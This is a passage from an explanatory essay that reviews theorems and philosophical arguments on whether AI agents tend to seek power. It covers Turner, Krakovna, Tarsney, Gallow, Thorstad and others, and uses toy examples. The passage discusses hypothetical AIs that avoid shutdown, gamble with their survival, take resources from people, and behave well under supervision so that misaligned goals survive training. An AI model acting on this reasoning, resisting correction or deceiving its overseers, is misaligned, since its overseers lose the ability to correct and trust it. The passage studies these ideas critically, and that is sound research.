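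These rules cover more in a restaurant. A chef who cares only about the restaurant's long-term success doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so the chef avoids wasting any ingredient or tool that might be useful. It also helps to be predictable and to put the eggs where the other chefs can find them. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for nearly every task, much as the items on Bostrom's list are useful for nearly every goal. But this chef has no reason to hoard them, because the restaurant does better when the other chefs can use them too.

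Wentworth and Lorell think this might be a way to build *corrigible* AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it. They suggest building a system with no final goal, only goals like the chef's. It would try not to interfere with any subgoal that is useful for many purposes, so it would rarely interfere with people, whatever they wanted.

A commenter on the post objects that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. The same chef might happily ruin a taxi driver in another city, as the post concedes. The commenter predicts that an AI that cared only about generally useful things would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and asks why it would let anyone else spend the money in its pocket. One reply is that the AI might build many robots, but would do so without disrupting other plans and would make the robots easy for others to use.

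The objection is stronger for the agents that worry people. A paperclip maximiser building a factory will take care not to ruin its own supply of steel, but it has no similar reason to protect a hospital unless the hospital helps it make paperclips. To get an AI that leaves everyone's options open, designers would have to make it care about other agents' plans as well as its own, and decide what it should do when two people need the same plot of land. Wentworth and Lorell present their idea as a starting point for research. They suggest, for example, training a system to solve problems alongside many others and seeing whether it develops considerate habits.

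### Benevolent goals

An AI with an ordinary goal can have a reason to seek power. A charity that wants to cure a disease raises money, hires talented people and tries not to go bankrupt. A benevolent AI would have similar reasons to want laboratories and computers, and might want far more resources than a charity does. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence could use extra matter and energy to create additional lives and civilisations, which could take much more than one planet's resources. Someone who thought that more happy lives were always better could want to use all the matter and energy available.

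A kind goal can even give an AI more reason to resist being switched off. Thorstad quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. In Russell's story, the AI gives every living person tumours because this is the fastest way to test its drugs. One death every 3.5 seconds is about 25,000 a day, so if a one-day pause delayed the cure by a day, an AI that cared only about preventing those deaths would count the pause as a disaster.

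Thorstad thinks such stories fit systems that take instructions literally better than language models, which understand a great deal about morality. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone to speed up research on a cure, and it refused, saying that its aim was to end suffering. This shows that the model could recognise the problem when someone pointed it out. It is much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it found a less obvious harmful plan while searching for the fastest cure.

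A benevolent AI would be less likely than a paperclip maximiser to accept a plan that hurt people, because it would count the harm against the plan. But if it valued people's health and happiness and gave no weight to their control over their own lives, it might still take that control away for their own good. An AI that aimed only to count the grains of sand on one small beach by Friday would have a much stranger goal, but it might never have a reason to interfere with anyone.

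## Theorems that most reward functions favour keeping options open

Examples of single goals, such as buying a stick of gum, can't settle how many goals give an agent a reason to survive. Researchers have tried to count them, mostly in *Markov decision processes*, which are simple mathematical worlds where an agent moves between states by choosing actions. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each next state. The agent collects a state's reward for each step it spends there, and a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. An *optimal policy* is a way of choosing actions that earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

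### Eighteen arrangements out of 24

Suppose the nail factory's AI has finished a job. It can shut down, which puts it in a state it can never leave, or it can continue, spending one step changing over the machines and then choosing permanently between making nails, screws or wire. Being shut down has a reward like any other state, so an AI that wanted above all to be off would get its highest reward there.

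There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states. A very patient agent heads for the final state with the highest reward, because it will collect that reward for so long that the changeover hardly matters. In 6 arrangements, being shut down has the highest reward. In the other 18, nails, screws or wire has the highest reward, so continuing is best.

An impatient agent may choose differently. Suppose the changeover step earns nothing and the four rewards are 10, 8, 6 and 0. Continuing delays the final reward by one step, so it is better only if the reward for being shut down is lower than γ times the best of the other three.

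| Reward for being shut down | Arrangements | Best choice at γ = 0.9 | Best choice at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | Shut down | Shut down |
| 8 | 6 | Continue | Shut down |
| 6 | 6 | Continue | Shut down |
| 0 | 6 | Continue | Continue |

At γ = 0.9 continuing is still best in 18 arrangements, but at γ = 0.5 it is best in only 6.

### Power, and what "most" means

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of count into general theorems. They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

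power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

Here V(s, R) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns under R, starting from *s*. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In the factory, suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down can get only one of these numbers, so its power is the average, 1/2. During the changeover it can still choose the best of three, so its power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers. Power here is the ability to do well by many different standards, and an agent can have it without controlling anybody.

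"Most" also has a special meaning. Turner and colleagues consider every way of rearranging a reward function's numbers among the states. A claim that one state has more power than another, or that one action rather than another is optimal, holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever the starting numbers, it is true for at least as many rearrangements as the reverse claim. Every rearrangement counts equally, however unlikely a designer would be to choose it.

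To compare options, the theorems use *visit patterns*, which record how often a policy would put the agent in each state, after discounting. One set of patterns contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every pattern in the second set into one from the first. The two main theorems are:

- **More options give more power.** If the visit patterns available from state A contain a copy of those available from state B, then A has at least as much power as B for most reward functions, at any discount rate.
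- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Suppose two actions lead to separate regions that the agent cannot reach in any other way. If the visit patterns available through one action contain a copy of those available through the other, then the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions.

The proofs work by swapping rewards. Whenever shutting down is best for the patient factory AI, swapping the rewards for shutting down and making nails gives nails the highest reward, so continuing becomes best. The swap never turns two different arrangements of rewards into the same one, so at least as many arrangements favour continuing as favour shutting down.

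Neither theorem applies exactly to the factory, because the changeover delays the final state by a step. Turner and colleagues also have a result for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, for which such delays don't matter. These agents tend not to stay for ever in any particular state if they could stay in others instead. A robot may still pass through the centre of a room, but it can't leave the shutdown state once it enters, so it tends to avoid being shut down. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it best to avoid a nearby ghost, even if they don't resemble the game's usual score.

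More power doesn't always make an action optimal. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can move to a state with power 3/4, from which it can reach three final states, or to a state with power 2/3, from which it can reach only two of them. With random rewards, moving to the more powerful state is optimal only a third of the time and is a detour otherwise.

### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the tendency to keep options open doesn't require optimality. An agent's way of making decisions only has to be *retargetable*, meaning that rearranging its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. If each setting that leads to shutdown has *n* rearrangements that lead to continuing, and no two of these rearrangements coincide, then at least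 *n* times as many settings lead to continuing as to shutdown. In the factory AI's case, the reward for shutdown can be swapped with any of three others, so *n* is 3 and at least three-quarters of the settings lead to continuing, which matches the 18 out of 24.

The theorem also covers an agent that picks one of the four final states at random, since three of them involve continuing. Such an agent wants nothing, so "tends to seek power" describes where it is likely to end up, not its motive. An agent that shuts down regardless of its settings isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

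Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Montezuma's Revenge to connect retargetability with ability. Suppose a learning program gets more reward for holding a key than for holding a sword, and the first room has a key but no sword. The program can stay in that room. If we swap the two rewards, a program that explores well will leave to find the sword. DQN, an early game-playing program, never learned to leave the first room, so no change of reward could make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, in which case the tendency to keep options open should grow with capability.

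In the same game, the result depends on which rewards are rearranged. Suppose the player has five possible actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If we rearrange the rewards for immediate actions, climbing down is best only one time in five, so most agents die. If we instead rearrange the rewards for later outcomes, most agents climb down, because a living player can reach many more outcomes than a dead one. Turner and Tadepalli regard agents that are retargetable only over actions as less worrying, but also less useful.

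### Goals that fit the training

Developers don't choose reward functions at random, and training rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only *training-compatible* goals, under which everything the trained agent did in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, these goals include both reaching the coin and reaching the end.

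They then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Rewards for states it never visited in training don't affect whether a goal fits the training, so these rewards can change places freely. In this model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but can return to certain other states again and again. Let *v* be the discounted number of visits it can make to one of these states. If shutting down is best, then

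shutdown reward ≥ *v* × reward for the other state

For a patient enough agent, *v* is greater than 1, so the shutdown reward must be the larger of the two. After a swap, the agent can collect that larger reward repeatedly, so shutting down is no longer best. If there are *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% with nine states.

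The proof assumes that no state from training is reachable from the new situation. Since each state in the model has its own reward, training then provides no information about the rewards of the states that are reachable. However, a neural network doesn't learn a separate reward for each state. An AI that has learned to value output in a hundred factories will probably value it in the next one, and an AI that has learned to accept shutdown in many situations may accept it in a new one.

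Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible ones, and that no reward is negative. If the agent instead received a negative reward for every step it ran and zero reward while off, it would do best to shut down at once. They list these assumptions and hope that others will relax them. Until someone does, the result gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* makes the same point about theorems with substantial assumptions in general.

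### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Thorstad objects that theorems of this kind concern staying switched on and keeping options open, whereas the fear is that AI will disempower humanity. By Turner and colleagues' definition, an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to save them. They conjecture, but don't prove, that patient agents will also gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad adds, following Gallow, that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

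A defender can reply that people might switch the agent off, so staying on could require controlling them. This is plausible if they are determined to switch it off. But an agent might also stay on by being useful or by hiding a copy of itself, so the reply depends on facts about the situation that the theorems don't contain.

An older model, from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), deals with resources directly. It divides the world into regions. The agent spends resources on actions in each region, and some actions produce new resources. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total. A plan for one region is a *cheap lunch* if it returns everything it uses and at some point yields more. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually produce more energy than was used to make them.

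If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it will take resources from that region when doing so yields more than it uses and lets the agent do better elsewhere. If it does care, it will still take them when the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there. The model also implies that the agent will trade with people only while trade gains it more than taking what they have.

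Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with regions made of bits. Burning a 1 yields a unit of energy, which can turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere. Suppose the factory's AI values each 1 in the factory at 10 and each 1 in the region where people live at 9. Burning a 1 in the people's region to make one in the factory raises the total value by 1, so the AI will continue until it runs out of 1s to burn or the factory is full. Until then, it will burn the 1s in the people's region just as it would if it valued them at 0.

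Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds an indifferent agent's behaviour unsurprising, noting that people who care little about coffee beans grind them up every morning. If the agent does care, the outcome depends on weights that its designers presumably choose. If the human region had a weight of 11, the AI would move resources towards people. A value function that prioritised the worst-off region could also stop the AI from taking all of that region's resources. Thorstad objects that such models treat an agent as wise enough to overpower humanity but too simple to have more sophisticated values.

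Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly answer this by pointing out that a high weight doesn't make the AI leave people alone. It will fill much of their region with 1s, and what people want is complicated and may have little to do with the number of 1s. This is a serious worry, but it depends on the AI's values missing what people care about, and the theorems don't show that they will. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner also calls it a big assumption that an AI's utility function must depend on resources. Turner's own theorems don't need this assumption, but they prove nothing directly about resources.

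### Dreamland

Thorstad's most inventive objection reverses the prediction by replacing the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, and the theorem about keeping options open implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal.

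If nine dream states replace the one shutdown state in the factory example, there are twelve final states, and a dream state has the highest reward in nine out of every twelve arrangements of the rewards. Three-quarters of patient agents therefore go to Dreamland, the same share that refused to shut down before.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two bad choices. If they accept the prediction, developers could remove the danger by offering AIs a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike, they give up counting states, which was their reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

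One reply is that most reward functions favour Dreamland only because the example leaves out most of the world. A computer that is free to act could be in any state it could be in while locked in Dreamland, and the world outside contains a great deal besides the computer, so a complete list would put more states outside. But hardly any goal would distinguish between most of these extra states. A single nail that could lie in ten thousand different places on the factory floor adds ten thousand states to the count for continuing, and they should not make anyone more confident that an AI will resist shutdown.

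The objection therefore succeeds against the counting argument, because the count depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states. It doesn't affect Omohundro's original argument about particular goals. An AI that wants nails gets none in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has, so it has the same reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid being shut down. That also makes Dreamland a poor safety device for that AI.

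### What rearranged rewards imply about a real agent

Suppose an agent's reward for being shut down is 3 and its other rewards are all 2 or less. Most rearrangements of these numbers would favour staying on. But the agent acts on the rewards it has, so it will shut down. Thorstad calls facts about rearrangements "motivationally inert", because they don't directly affect what a particular agent does.

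They would matter if the agent could easily have had the rearranged values instead. Thorstad doubts this and gives a human example. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her might value helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person was lucky not to become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but hardly changes the chance that the person will commit one.

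Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power only if we have no prior information, and that we do have some, because designers usually try to specify good rewards. They add that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That could well be true, but it is a claim about how hard rewards are to design, and counting rearrangements provides little evidence for it.

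If trained goals are not random draws, they could be safer or more dangerous than random goals. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith considers the hopeful possibility that people who try to train systems not to seek power in unintended ways could do so without much difficulty. Evolution produced ambitious humans, but nobody was directing it to prevent ambition. He still expects systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic goals to act, by default, on the incentive to seek power.

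*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo and colleagues, 2022) describes how training could strengthen misaligned goals. A system with far-reaching misaligned goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, and the reward would strengthen the goals behind it. This explains how such goals could survive training, but not how a system would acquire them. Evidence about what training produces can help to decide whether it would, but a larger number of rearranged reward functions that favour keeping options open can't.

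### Turner's later warnings

Turner has since warned against reading the theorems about optimal policies as predictions about trained networks. After a conference accepted the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues updated it to point out that optimal policies can be "qualitatively divorced" from the policies that real systems learn.

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) explains why. Some textbook algorithms work backwards from every reward in the environment until the agent's policy takes all of them into account. If a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding, such an algorithm eventually sends the agent there to get it. Real training instead strengthens whatever led to reward in situations the system actually met, so a system that never tries the drug never learns to seek it. Nor could an AI discover every reward by trying every action, because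 it would soon destroy itself.

A network can therefore earn high reward in training without following the optimal policy anywhere else. Turner and Tadepalli avoid part of this problem because their theorem covers any retargetable training process. But they only speculate that training advanced systems with different rewards would give them different internal goals, some of which would require power. Experiments are needed to find out whether that is true of large neural networks.

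In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, from March 2024, Turner went further and said there was no good evidence that future language models would become an existential risk without anyone giving them a large-scale task. Turner still worried about people turning AIs into agents and instructing them to complete large projects. That worry doesn't depend on what most reward functions favour, because a large project itself gives an agent a reason to stay switched on.

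## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown?

Turner's theorems about keeping options open assume that an agent collects a reward at every step and adds the rewards up. Some goals don't fit this assumption, such as caring only about how things stand on one particular date. The philosophers Christian Tarsney and Dmitri Gallow each drop the assumption and give a value to each complete outcome instead. Both ask what we could predict about an agent if we knew that it chose rationally but knew nothing about its goals. They represent this ignorance by drawing the agent's values at random, but they reach different conclusions.

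### A random agent

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney represents a series of choices as a tree. Either the agent or chance decides which branch is taken at each branching point, and every path ends in one of a fixed list of outcomes. Suppose the nail factory will end up making nails, screws or wire. Any plan the AI could follow gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a *lottery*. The lottery (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is a 50% chance of nails, 30% of screws and 20% of wire. Roughly, one position in the tree gives the agent more power than another if it lets the agent choose from a wider range of lotteries.

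Tarsney's *random agent* is an expected utility maximiser whose utilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. Tarsney doesn't say exactly how to draw them, but sets three conditions:

- No outcome has an advantage, so swapping the utilities of nails and wire gives an equally probable set of goals.
- Every range of possible utilities has some chance of coming up.
- There is no chance that the agent values all outcomes equally, because it would then have no goal.

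The agent picks at random between options it values equally, and it is certain that its goals won't change. Tarsney compares positions in four ways and proves how a random agent would choose under each:

| Comparison | What the more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and more | Is more likely to choose it |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, with room to move in every direction from each | Almost surely chooses it |
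| Relabelled inclusion | As for inclusion, after swapping the names of some outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose it |
| Relabelled interiority | As for interiority, after swapping the names of some outcomes | Is more likely to choose it, but not certain to |

As an example of inclusion, suppose the AI can move to a position that offers nails or screws, or to one that offers nails, screws or wire. Ignoring ties, there is a one in three chance that wire is its favourite, in which case it chooses the position with more options. Otherwise both positions offer its favourite, so it picks at random. It therefore chooses the position with more options with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

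Interiority rules out this indifference. Suppose one position leaves all three products equally likely, while another lets the AI raise the probability of any one product to 40%, leaving the others at 30% each. An AI with utilities of 1 for nails, 0.5 for screws and 0 for wire expects a utility of 0.5 from the first position and 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55 from the second. An AI with any other goal also gains something, because it can always move some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

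The AI would even take a risk to get the better position. If failure would leave the factory making wire, the attempt is worthwhile as long as (1 − p) × 0.55 is more than 0.5, where p is the chance of failure. This AI would therefore accept a chance of failure of up to about 9%.

Tarsney argues that these comparisons cover several items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, so it has only one lottery. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival offers every lottery that destruction does, and usually more. Free information never takes a lottery away, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power come close to interiority if they help with any goal at all.

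Each of these claims is somewhat idealised. For example, people may react differently to an idle machine than to a destroyed one. Tarsney also accepts that real options rarely, if ever, satisfy inclusion or interiority exactly, because almost every choice closes off something.

### When a larger set of options doesn't help

Relabelling is meant to make the comparison less demanding. If we don't know what an agent wants, its power shouldn't depend on which particular outcomes it controls. Control over nails and screws should count the same as control over screws and wire. But this comparison predicts much less, as one of Tarsney's examples shows. Suppose the AI can go up or down, with these chances of each product:

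| Option | Nails | Screws | Wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, then first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, then second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the names of nails and screws, "up" becomes identical to the first lottery available after going down, so after relabelling, going down offers the same lottery plus another. Wire has the same probability in every lottery, so only the values of nails and screws affect the choice. If nails are worth 1 and screws 0, going up is worth 1/2, while the lotteries below are worth 1/3 and 1/6. If screws are worth 1 and nails 0, going up is worth 1/3, while the lotteries below are worth 1/2 and 2/3. The AI goes down exactly when it prefers screws to nails, which happens half the time. The extra lottery doesn't change the odds of going down, because it only benefits agents that would have gone down anyway.

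Relabelled interiority makes the more powerful position the likelier choice, but an agent can still have good reason to turn it down. In Tarsney's example, an agent chooses between a position where it can pick either of two outcomes for certain and one where a coin toss decides between two different outcomes. An agent that prefers both of the coin-toss outcomes to the other two will give up its power to choose. If the four utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent takes the position with the choice about 71% of the time.

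### Why there is no complete scale of power

These comparisons leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can always identify the position that a random agent is more likely to choose. This limit applies to any attempt to fill the gaps by giving every position a power score, such as the average of the highest probabilities the agent could give to each set of outcomes.

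The proof uses two positions that suit different kinds of agent. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the *veto* position, the agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the *boost* position, it can give one outcome a probability of 3/12 and the other nine 1/12 each.

| Agent | Veto is worth | Boost is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome worth 0, the rest worth 1 | 1 | 11/12 |
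| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, the rest worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easy-to-please agent wants the veto, while the hard-to-please agent wants the boost. Tarsney's three conditions allow distributions of goals in which nearly all agents are easy to please, and others in which nearly all are hard to please, so neither ranking of the veto and the boost holds in both cases.

To predict the choice, we would need to know something about the agent's goals. An AI that wants only to prevent a few disasters is much easier to please than one that is satisfied only if the whole world becomes paperclips, so the two might pursue quite different kinds of power.

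### Nearly absolute power

The gaps matter less for an agent that could gain *absolute power*, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing could be better for an expected utility maximiser, whatever it wants, and a position close to absolute power is worth almost as much. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence will predict more about AIs that have a good chance of gaining such power than about AIs in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and pursuing power is usually very risky. Whether a particular agent would try still depends, as with the factory AI's takeover, on its chance of success and on how well it expects to do if it doesn't try.

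One agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Once people want different things and won't give way, one person's power starts to limit another's, so conflict between AIs and humans depends partly on what both want. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent would have reason to disempower others.

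### Gallow's three biases

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives a random value to each complete history of the world that Sia thinks possible. The values have the same average, are symmetric around it, and are independent, so knowing how much Sia values one history doesn't help predict how much it values any other. Gallow includes Sia's own choices in these histories, so two actions can never lead to exactly the same history, and Sia may care how a result came about. For instance, an agent that values calculating digits of pi might not want to stop calculating to convert humanity into computers.

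With only two fixed plans to choose from, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one involves seizing the world's steel and the other involves gardening. With three or more options, or with further choices later on, the odds can become uneven, and Gallow finds three biases of this kind.

**Leaving less to chance.** Suppose one action leads to a certain outcome and another could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability. The value of the uncertain action is an average of four random numbers, so it is less likely to be extremely high or extremely low. If Sia's values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the spread of an action's expected utility is proportional to

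√(Σ P(w)²)

where P(w) is the probability that the action leads to history w. This gives 1 for a certain outcome and 1/2 for four equally likely ones. If Sia chooses between two certain actions and this uncertain one, it picks the uncertain one about 28% of the time and each of the others about 36% of the time. The bias is small, and Gallow proves that no option out of three can fall below 25%.

It is also unclear whether this bias favours anything on Bostrom's list. Self-improvement may leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what a more intelligent version of itself would choose. A reader of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, suggested that a world without other agents would be more predictable, so the bias might favour eliminating them. Gallow replied that the bias depends on how predictable the whole of history is, including how people would respond to the attempt, which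 might be very hard to foresee.

**Preserving desires.** Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two histories, while changing them leaves it with only one. If the values it assigns to these three histories come from the same distribution, each history is equally likely to be the best, so Sia keeps its desires two times out of three. This calculation assumes that Sia judges the future by its present desires, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires this.

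Sia is biased towards options that leave it more choices later. Suppose it can take a prize today and end the game, or wait for one of nine other prizes on later days. Today's prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten, so Sia waits the other nine times. The bias towards preserving desires arises in the same way, because keeping its desires leaves Sia with more to choose from.

This bias can make Sia gamble with its survival. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. If the game has at most ten rounds, Sia has eleven plans, ten of which begin by playing. Although these plans leave more to chance, Gallow finds that Sia is much more likely to play the first round than to take the safe option. Playing all ten rounds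 would leave it with a 16% chance of surviving.

So a bias towards having more possible choices isn't a bias towards staying alive. The example also shows that random desires are strange, and hardly anyone would build an AI with them. A history in which Sia dies in the first round is as likely to be its favourite as one in which it lives for a million years.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources. Some people argue that a superintelligence would seek resources because getting them would have few downsides for it. Gallow answers that a downside is just something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is already assuming something about its desires. This is right about downsides such as boredom or guilt, but less convincing about time and energy, because a more capable agent can often get the same resources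 with less of both, leaving more for whatever it wants.

### Equal odds between two plans

A reader of the draft raised a stronger objection. Even if Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, its favourite plan could still be likely to start in a particular way. Suppose there are 100 plans, each equally likely to be Sia's favourite, and 99 of them begin by building a better machine. Sia's favourite plan then has a 99% chance of beginning with the machine.

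Gallow accepted that having more plans of this kind would count in their favour, but thought these plans might also leave more to chance. Gallow didn't know which effect would be larger. The reader then proposed a case without either effect. Sia can make small changes to the world, or first develop a technology that makes every later change ten times as large. Nothing is left to chance, and the technology doesn't give Sia more actions to choose from. The reader still expected most random goals to favour developing it.

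Whether they would depends on Gallow's assumption that the values of different histories are independent. If they are, a hundred nearby histories are as good a selection as a hundred distant ones, and the technology is useless. But as another reader objected, we should expect an agent to value similar histories similarly. If moving one nail by a millimetre hardly changes a history's value, nearby histories all have about the same value, and being able to reach more distant ones gives Sia a real choice.

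For example, suppose the value of a world changes like a random walk as Sia moves away from its starting point. The improvement it can expect from the best world within reach then grows with the square root of how far it can go. Technology that lets it go ten times as far would roughly triple the expected improvement. The independence assumption therefore removes one of the main reasons for wanting technology or resources. This weakens Gallow's negative conclusion about them, though it doesn't show how much an agent would risk to get them.

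### Where Tarsney and Gallow disagree

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Suppose the factory AI can either shut down or stay on and choose between nails, screws and wire. Gallow's model then has four possible histories, and if their values come from the same distribution, the AI stays on three times out of four. This matches the 18 out of 24 arrangements found by counting rewards. Tarsney would also expect a random agent to favour staying on, if it could get the result of shutdown by staying on and doing nothing. In the Russian roulette game, Tarsney's comparisons yield no prediction, because someone who has played a round can no longer be certain of staying alive.

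The main difference between Tarsney and Gallow is what they count as an outcome. For Tarsney, two actions can lead to the same outcome, so one position can offer everything another does and more. Gallow includes the action in the outcome, so no position can offer everything a different one does, and only the comparisons that relabel outcomes could still apply. Gallow is literally right, because an AI that stays on and does nothing leaves a different history from one that shuts down, but an AI that wants only nails doesn't care about that difference. Tarsney's model suits an agent like this, which cares about results and not how it gets them. Gallow's allows for an agent that would refuse to deceive an inspector even if lying led to the same number of nails.

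Gallow stresses that an agent can be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being likely to exterminate humanity. But Tarsney points out that a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. Both points are sound. Gallow is objecting to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, and an outcome can be too probable to accept without being the default.

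### Are unknown goals random goals?

Neither philosopher claims that real AI systems have random goals. Tarsney says that future AIs might predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power. Gallow finds it reasonable to think that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task, but sets this aside to test Bostrom's argument. Their results are therefore conditional on goals being random, and anyone who uses them to forecast what a trained system will do needs a reason to treat its goals that way.

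The usual reason is the *principle of indifference*, which says to give every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The online post *counting arguments in ai safety* explains what is wrong with this, using a puzzle named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then pick a random chord, a straight line between two points on the edge. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means:

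- If we pick two random points on the edge and join them, it is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, it is 1/2.
- If we pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord, it is 1/4.

Each method treats its own possibilities as equally likely, and the question gives us no basis for choosing among the methods. The same problem arises for goals, as it did for counts of states in Dreamland. If the factory's outcomes are nails, screws and wire, a random agent has a one in three chance of liking nails best. If the list contains only "nails" and "something else", the chance is one in two. Tarsney avoids choosing one exact distribution but requires all the outcomes on a list to be treated equally, so the odds still depend on how the list divides the outcomes.

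*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), by Belrose and Pope, tests the principle against what training does. In one experiment, a neural network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost all the functions that give the right answers to those 992 problems get most of the others wrong, so someone who counted functions would have expected the network to fail on new problems.

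This is strong evidence that training doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the examples, but weaker evidence that it picks good goals, because the agent that collected useless keys was also competent in new mazes.

Belrose and Pope also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply indifference only to the most basic factors that explain everything else. This might justify treating goals as random if an AI had a separate component that stored its goal and directed the rest of the system. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a component, and think an AI's "goal" is usually just a convenient description of many learned habits. If they are right, it makes little sense to draw a goal at random without considering the habits it describes.

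One commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* defends counting as a starting point. Like Robert Miles, the commenter thinks friendly AIs are a tiny minority of the possible ones. The commenter adds that this is true on almost any reasonable way of listing them, and that making friendly AIs common would require a lot of specific information. The post's author replies that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it provides less the further it is from how developers actually train AI systems.

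The analogy shows that selection can make a rare trait common, which is a reason to doubt confident predictions of disaster. It doesn't justify a confident prediction of safety, because nobody yet knows how reliably training selects for concern about people. As another reader of Gallow's draft argued, the only distribution of goals that isn't arbitrary is the one that actual training produces. Finding out what that distribution looks like requires experiments.

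One of Tarsney's results hardly depends on the assumption that an agent's goals are random. If a position extends an agent's options in every direction, every expected utility maximiser with any preference among the outcomes will want it, whether its goals came from training, design or a random draw. The assumption therefore matters least when the gain in power is broadest.

But even this result would fail for an agent that objected to taking power. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should consider aversion to power as likely as attraction to it, so the agent might still be more likely to seek power on balance. We know more about real AI systems, however, because developers can reward a system for accepting correction and penalise it for grabbing control. Thorstad draws a similar lesson from Gallow, that nobody can show agents will seek power in a harmful way without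 making substantial assumptions about them.

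## Do capable systems act as consistent goal-maximisers?

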